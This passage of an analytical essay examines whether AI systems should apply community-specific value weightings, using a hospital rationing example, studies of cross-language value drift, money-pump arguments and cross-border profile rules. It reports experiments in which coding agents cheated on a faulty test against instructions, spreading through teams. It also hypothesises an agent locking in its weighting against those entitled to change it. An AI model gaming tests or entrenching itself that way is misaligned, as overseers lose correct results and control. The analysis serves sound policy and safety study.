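If a regulator collected those instructions, it might find that two hospitals with the same model trade benefit against equity at different rates. Metric pluralists would expect this. Their critics worry about fragmentation, a loss of coherent, predictable or accountable behaviour because a system acts on different weightings in different places. The worry combines four risks:

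- Incoherent choices: the system undoes its own work because its weighting changes partway through a task.
- Unpredictability: users can't tell how the system will treat them, because they don't know which weighting it is using.
- Weaker accountability: when a decision goes wrong, the developer, the hospital and the body that wrote the profile can each blame the others.
- Erosion of the shared floor: an exception meant for one community spreads to others, or a local profile weakens a constraint that should hold everywhere.

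Giving every community the same weighting would not remove all of these risks, because models already vary in ways that nobody chose.

### Variation nobody chose

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) analyses 309,815 conversations in which users brought Claude a subjective task. Anthropic sampled equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages people use most with Claude, taking about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. Software marked each of 339 values as present or absent in Claude's replies. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed, then looked for values that tended to appear together. They found four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour about uncertainty versus polished, confident execution.

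Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. It was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality.

According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four axes capture only 15% of the variation between conversations that remained after the controls, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned the labels. Anthropic tested the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out some bias between languages.

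The models also differ slightly from one another. On the first axis, Opus 4.6 averaged 0.09 standard deviations towards deference, and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution. If both sets of conversations follow normal curves with a spread of one standard deviation, this gap of 0.33 means the curves overlap by 87%. But when a company replaces the older model with the newer one, the shift affects all its users at once, whatever weighting their communities had chosen.

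Some variation between languages may be welcome, since languages have their own conventions of politeness. It becomes a difference in weighting only if, for example, a Hindi speaker who asks about a plan learns less about its flaws than someone who asks in another language.

Even then, this would be drift and not metric pluralism, because no community of Hindi speakers asked for gentler feedback or can reverse it. Anthropic says that Claude's values vary "in ways we didn't deliberately choose", and it does not yet know which features of the training data are responsible or how much of the variation is desirable. A language is also a poor stand-in for a community. Arabic speakers in Morocco and Iraq may want different things, and a bilingual user in Delhi can get a different mix of values by switching to English.

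*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) found that translating survey questions into a language did not necessarily make a model's answers most similar to those of that language's speakers. Asking the model to take a particular country's perspective brought its answers closer to those of people in that country, but the answers could reflect harmful stereotypes.

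AI models that follow the same rules can still come to behave differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had language models write more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one, an internet company that serves rich cities and poor rural areas asks whether to charge the poor areas less. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price for equity reasons, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. The researchers gave the requests to 12 models from four companies and scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). On more than 220,000 requests, at least two models differed significantly. On more than 70,000, the split was much wider, with some models favouring a value that others opposed. The requests were designed to be hard, so these figures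 do not measure how often models disagree in ordinary use.

Five of the 12 models came from OpenAI, which trains its models to follow its Model Spec. On the requests where these five disagreed most, a majority of three AI judges found fault with all five answers 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Many of these cases exposed a contradiction or an ambiguity in the Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models seemed to settle trade-offs arbitrarily rather than intentionally or consistently. They caution that training data and other influences may explain some of the differences, and that they relied mainly on Claude models as judges. All 12 models refused more often when a request carried a risk of child grooming, so they had something like a shared minimum standard even where they settled trade-offs differently.

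These studies should not much encourage either universalists or metric pluralists. Writing one set of rules is not enough to produce the single weighting universalists want, and metric pluralists cannot count arbitrary differences in weighting as local choices.

Drift is also worse for users than an openly adopted local profile, which a patient can read and plan around. OpenAI promises to tell users when the law has made ChatGPT leave something out, and a hospital could name the profile behind each decision. But neither can disclose drift it doesn't know about. To find out whether its profile works, a hospital would have to separate the profile's effect from the effect of the language its doctors write in.

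### Switching profiles partway through

Suppose a single agent manages the hospital's rationing policy, and somebody keeps switching the agent between Profile 1 and Profile 2. The autonomy floor rules out policy C, and the hospital currently follows policy B. Each change of policy disrupts care enough to lower the score on every value by 0.02. Since the weights in a profile add up to 1, each change lowers the weighted total by 0.02 under either profile.

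| Stage | Policy | Benefit | Equity | Autonomy | Total under Profile 1 | Total under Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| After one change | A | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| After two changes | B | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Under Profile 1, A is better than B by 0.03, so the agent accepts a loss of 0.02 to move to A. Under Profile 2, B is better than A by 0.13, so it accepts another loss of 0.02 to move back. The hospital is back at B after losing 0.04, and both communities are worse off by their own standards. If the switching continued, the autonomy floor would stop it only after 15 changes, because one more would take autonomy below 0.3. If each change meant a loss of more than 0.03, the agent would never leave B.

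Philosophers call someone in this position a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells an example from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955). A job candidate prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. A dean charges $20 for each swap to a contract the candidate likes better, so after three swaps the candidate is back with the first contract and has lost $60. Such cases are supposed to show that circular preferences are irrational.

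The hospital's agent loses in the same way, but the example doesn't show that either profile is irrational. Gustafsson's arguments assume that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout. He contrasts this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players with different preferences each reason correctly and end up with a result that both like less than one they could have reached together. The hospital is more like the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each profile ranks the policies consistently and the communities have taken turns giving instructions.

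Metric pluralists can therefore reply that the agent serves different principals, the people or bodies on whose behalf it acts. An interpreter who speaks for the buyer in the morning and the seller in the afternoon does not contradict herself. If the agent runs A in one hospital and B in another, it never spends resources undoing its own work. This is a good reply when the hospitals are separate, but when two communities share a hospital, the agent does waste resources this way, even though nobody has been irrational.

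An agent that foresaw the switches could avoid the loop. If only the final policy mattered, under Profile 1 it would stay with B, at 0.69, rather than move to A and back, at 0.65. But it could also move to A and sign contracts that raised the penalty for the next change above 0.13, so that A would remain the best choice even under Profile 2. That would be worse than wasting 0.04, because the system would be protecting its current weighting from the people entitled to change it.

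A simpler remedy is for the hospital to select one profile before each case begins and keep it until the case closes. For a rationing policy, the case would be the whole term for which the board adopted it. Philosophers discuss a similar idea called resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even when you would now prefer to depart from it. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality does not require people to be resolute. *Money-Pump Arguments* goes further, arguing that following a plan against your present preferences is irrational and that adopting a plan doesn't remove your ability to abandon it. These objections concern what a rational person should do, but a hospital can remove the agent's ability to switch by having separate software refuse to load another profile.

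John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* suggests instead a committee that changes course only if every member agrees. Nobody can turn such a committee into a money pump, but it tends to keep whatever it already has. In the hospital's case, the community with Profile 2 would block a move from B to A, and the community with Profile 1 would block a move from A to B, so whoever chose the first policy would have settled the dispute.

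### Which profile applies across borders

The hospital needs a rule for selecting which profile applies to a case. Suppose a patient from a country that has adopted Profile 2 seeks treatment at a hospital in a country that has adopted Profile 1. A developer in a third country built the system. The patient belongs to a small, neglected group and would get a place under policy B but not under policy A.

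| Selection rule | Weights for benefit, equity and autonomy | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's location | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | B |
| Deployer's location | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | A |
| Location of those affected | Two profiles apply | No answer |
| Highest weight on each value, rescaled | 0.50, 0.42, 0.08 | B |
| Negotiated midpoint | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | B |

Selecting a policy by the user's location is easy to automate, but the user could be the patient at home or the doctor who types the request. If the user is the patient, policy B applies to her while policy A applies to everyone else in the queue. Patients assessed under different policies could then qualify for more treatment than the hospital has. The rule works much better for advice. A chatbot that helps the same patient decide whether to travel can use her own priorities, wherever the hospital is.

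The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital. Under the hospital's profile, the system treats everyone in the queue alike, and it is clear who must answer for the decision. The patient had no say in that profile, though this matters less if she could have gone elsewhere and knew the policy before she came.

European Union law has a similar rule for telemedicine. Care delivered entirely at a distance counts as taking place in the country where the provider is established. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to dental aligners that a German clinic planned and monitored while an Austrian dentist did the in-person work. German rules governed the remote part, and Austrian rules governed the in-person work. Two sets of rules could likewise govern one course of treatment at a hospital that relied on a remote AI service.

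The rule that sounds fairest, using the profile of the people affected, gives a clear answer only when they all live under the same profile. If the visitor gets a place, a local patient may lose one. The decision therefore affects both communities, and the rule doesn't determine which community's profile to use.

Using the strictest profile makes sense for floors, because a hospital can often meet two sets of minimum standards at once. Weights have no strictest version, because Profile 1 gives more weight to benefit and Profile 2 gives more to equity. Taking the higher weight for each value and rescaling gives a weighting that neither country adopted, under which B beats A by 0.73 to 0.67. Even for floors, the rule becomes harder to follow as countries are added, because their combined minimums may rule out every policy.

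The two countries could also negotiate a profile for patients who cross the border. They would do better to bargain over something they can divide than over the weights, because A and B tie at a benefit weight of 0.5625 and any compromise on the weights gives one side the policy it wanted and the other side nothing. For example, the hospital could keep policy A while the patient's country paid for some extra places and filled them by its own rules. This would be worth arranging if many patients crossed the border, but not for a single visitor.

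The developer's country has the weakest claim, because nobody there pays for the treatment, receives it or goes without it. The developer can still refuse to build something that falls below its minimum standards.

For decisions that allocate something scarce, the deployer's profile above a shared floor therefore seems the best default. It also helps with accountability. After a refusal, the hospital could say that the system decided, the developer that it only applied the hospital's profile, and the health board that the model misread the profile. Any of them might be right, and the patient has no way to find out. The hospital should have to answer to the patient in every case and settle responsibility with the others afterwards. A uniform system would leave one fewer party to blame, since the developer would have written both the weighting and the software.

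### Shopping for a lenient jurisdiction

If the deployer's location determines the profile, deployers have a reason to relocate. An insurer could register the subsidiary that assesses its claims in a country whose profile leads to more refusals. Under the EU's rule, a telemedicine company could similarly establish itself where oversight is loosest and serve patients in other member states from there.

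Companies could also choose a different profile for each case. Suppose an insurer has access to 20 profiles, each of which would refuse a certain kind of claim 10% of the time. If the refusals were independent, at least one profile would refuse the claim 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real profiles would agree more often, so the figure would be lower. But an insurer that could pick a profile after seeing the claim would still refuse far more people than any single profile would.

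To prevent this, a regulator could tie the profile to something hard to change, such as the place where the patient receives care. It could also require the insurer to fix the profile before it sees the claim and to log every profile it runs. Shopping for a profile is mostly harmless when the system is giving advice, since a user who prefers another community's priorities is free to follow them. It becomes dangerous if one profile unlocks help with something the floor should forbid, because anyone could then select that profile.

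Countries might also lower their standards to attract companies. A minimum standard that follows international consensus, as the European Court of Human Rights' standards partly do, could then fall as well as rise.

### Whether agents copy each other's exceptions

Agents with different profiles may work side by side and read each other's decisions. No study here tests this directly, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems that included a faulty test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. Passing the test required a cheat that the instructions forbade.

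When working alone, 7% of agents using one OpenAI model cheated. This rose to 94% among agents that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% among those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

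An agent using Profile 2 might similarly treat the accepted decisions of agents using Profile 1 as permission to do the same. The comparison is loose because all of Vaid's agents had the same rule and copied a violation of it, whereas a decision made under another community's profile may be proper there. The experiments also covered only programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Results also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

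The results suggest that keeping separate records for each profile would be safer than labelling each decision with its profile. Labels may not be enough, since telling agents that the record only described what teammates had done reduced one model's cheating rate just from 86% to 80%. Starting a fresh agent for each case might also help. Within the same conversation, agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who had not. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating, though most agents still cheated if the system had already accepted a cheat.

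### The cost of testing

Vaid's agents behaved very differently alone and in groups, so testing each profile in isolation could miss the worst failures. A developer with 20 profiles has 190 pairs that may interact (20 × 19 / 2). At 500 test cases each, it would need 10,000 cases for the profiles and another 95,000 for the pairs. With 40 profiles, it would have 780 pairs. If it also matters which agent acts first, the number of combinations doubles.

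The number of conversations to sample also grows with the number of languages and models. Anthropic's study covered 60 combinations of model and language. Offering 20 profiles in each would make 1,200 combinations, and sampling 5,000 conversations for each of those would require 6 million conversations. The developer would have to repeat at least some of this work after every update.

Developers can avoid much of the testing by preventing profiles from interacting. If each agent keeps one profile for the whole case and cannot read records made under another, most of the 190 pairs of profiles never interact. Developers can also test the floor by running the same forbidden requests under every profile, since the right answer is the same under all of them. But each profile would still need its own tests, and a company has little commercial reason to test a small community's profile as thoroughly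 as a large one's.

### The risks of uniformity

A single weighting takes less work to test, but any mistake in it is repeated everywhere. Suppose any weighting has a 5% chance of containing a serious error. If 20 hospitals share one weighting, there is a 5% chance that all 20 have the error. If each has its own and the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one hospital has an error but practically no chance that all of them do. On average, one hospital is affected either way. But a hospital with its own weighting can compare its refusals with those of the other 19 to spot an unusual error, which hospitals that share a weighting cannot do. Zhang and colleagues found flaws in OpenAI's rules similarly, by looking at where models disagreed.

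Local profiles protect only against errors in the weights. If 20 profiles run on the same model, and that model underestimates how much a group of patients would gain from treatment, the benefit scores will be wrong in every hospital. To guard against that, the hospitals would need different models as well.

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, defend inconsistency more directly. They argue that developers should keep conflicting measures of values such as fairness and privacy instead of choosing one. Some of these conflicts are mathematical. Suppose software flags patients as urgent. For any group, let p be the share who really are urgent, PPV the share of flagged patients who are urgent, FNR the share of urgent patients the software misses, and FPR the share of non-urgent patients it flags by mistake. Then:

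FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose half of the patients in one group and a fifth in another are urgent. In both groups, 80% of the patients the software flags as urgent are urgent (a PPV of 0.8), and the software misses 20% of urgent patients (an FNR of 0.2). It then wrongly flags 20% of non-urgent patients in the first group and 5% in the second (FPRs of 0.2 and 0.05), so non-urgent patients in the first group are four times as likely to be moved ahead in the queue by mistake. The software can be equal on all three measures only if the groups have the same share of urgent patients or it predicts perfectly.

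Dai and Xiao give three reasons for keeping all the measures. Each measure represents some people's idea of fairness, and each captures part of a concept that has no single definition. Also, a system trained to improve only one score tends to exploit that score's quirks, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In one medical imaging example they cite, adding a privacy requirement lowered a measure of accuracy by 2% on the internal test data but raised it by 5% at outside hospitals.

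They answer the objection that conflicting measures would confuse users and regulators by arguing that regulators can set an acceptable range for each measure. They cite a study of 18 real datasets that found many models come close to satisfying several incompatible definitions of fairness at once. They also propose a "Metric Provenance Sheet" that would explain what each measure captures, what it leaves out and whose values it reflects.

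This is a good argument against judging a system by one number, but a weaker one for local weights, because a universalist can measure equity in several ways and still trade it against benefit at the same rate everywhere. Tolerances can even favour a uniform policy. With C excluded, B is 0.03 short of the best total under Profile 1, while A is 0.13 short under Profile 2. If each community would tolerate a shortfall of 0.05, B would be acceptable to both, but A would be unacceptable under Profile 2.

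A hospital with a single official weighting could still get some of the benefit of disagreement by rerunning its cases under several other weightings. This would take almost no extra work once the system had scored the options.
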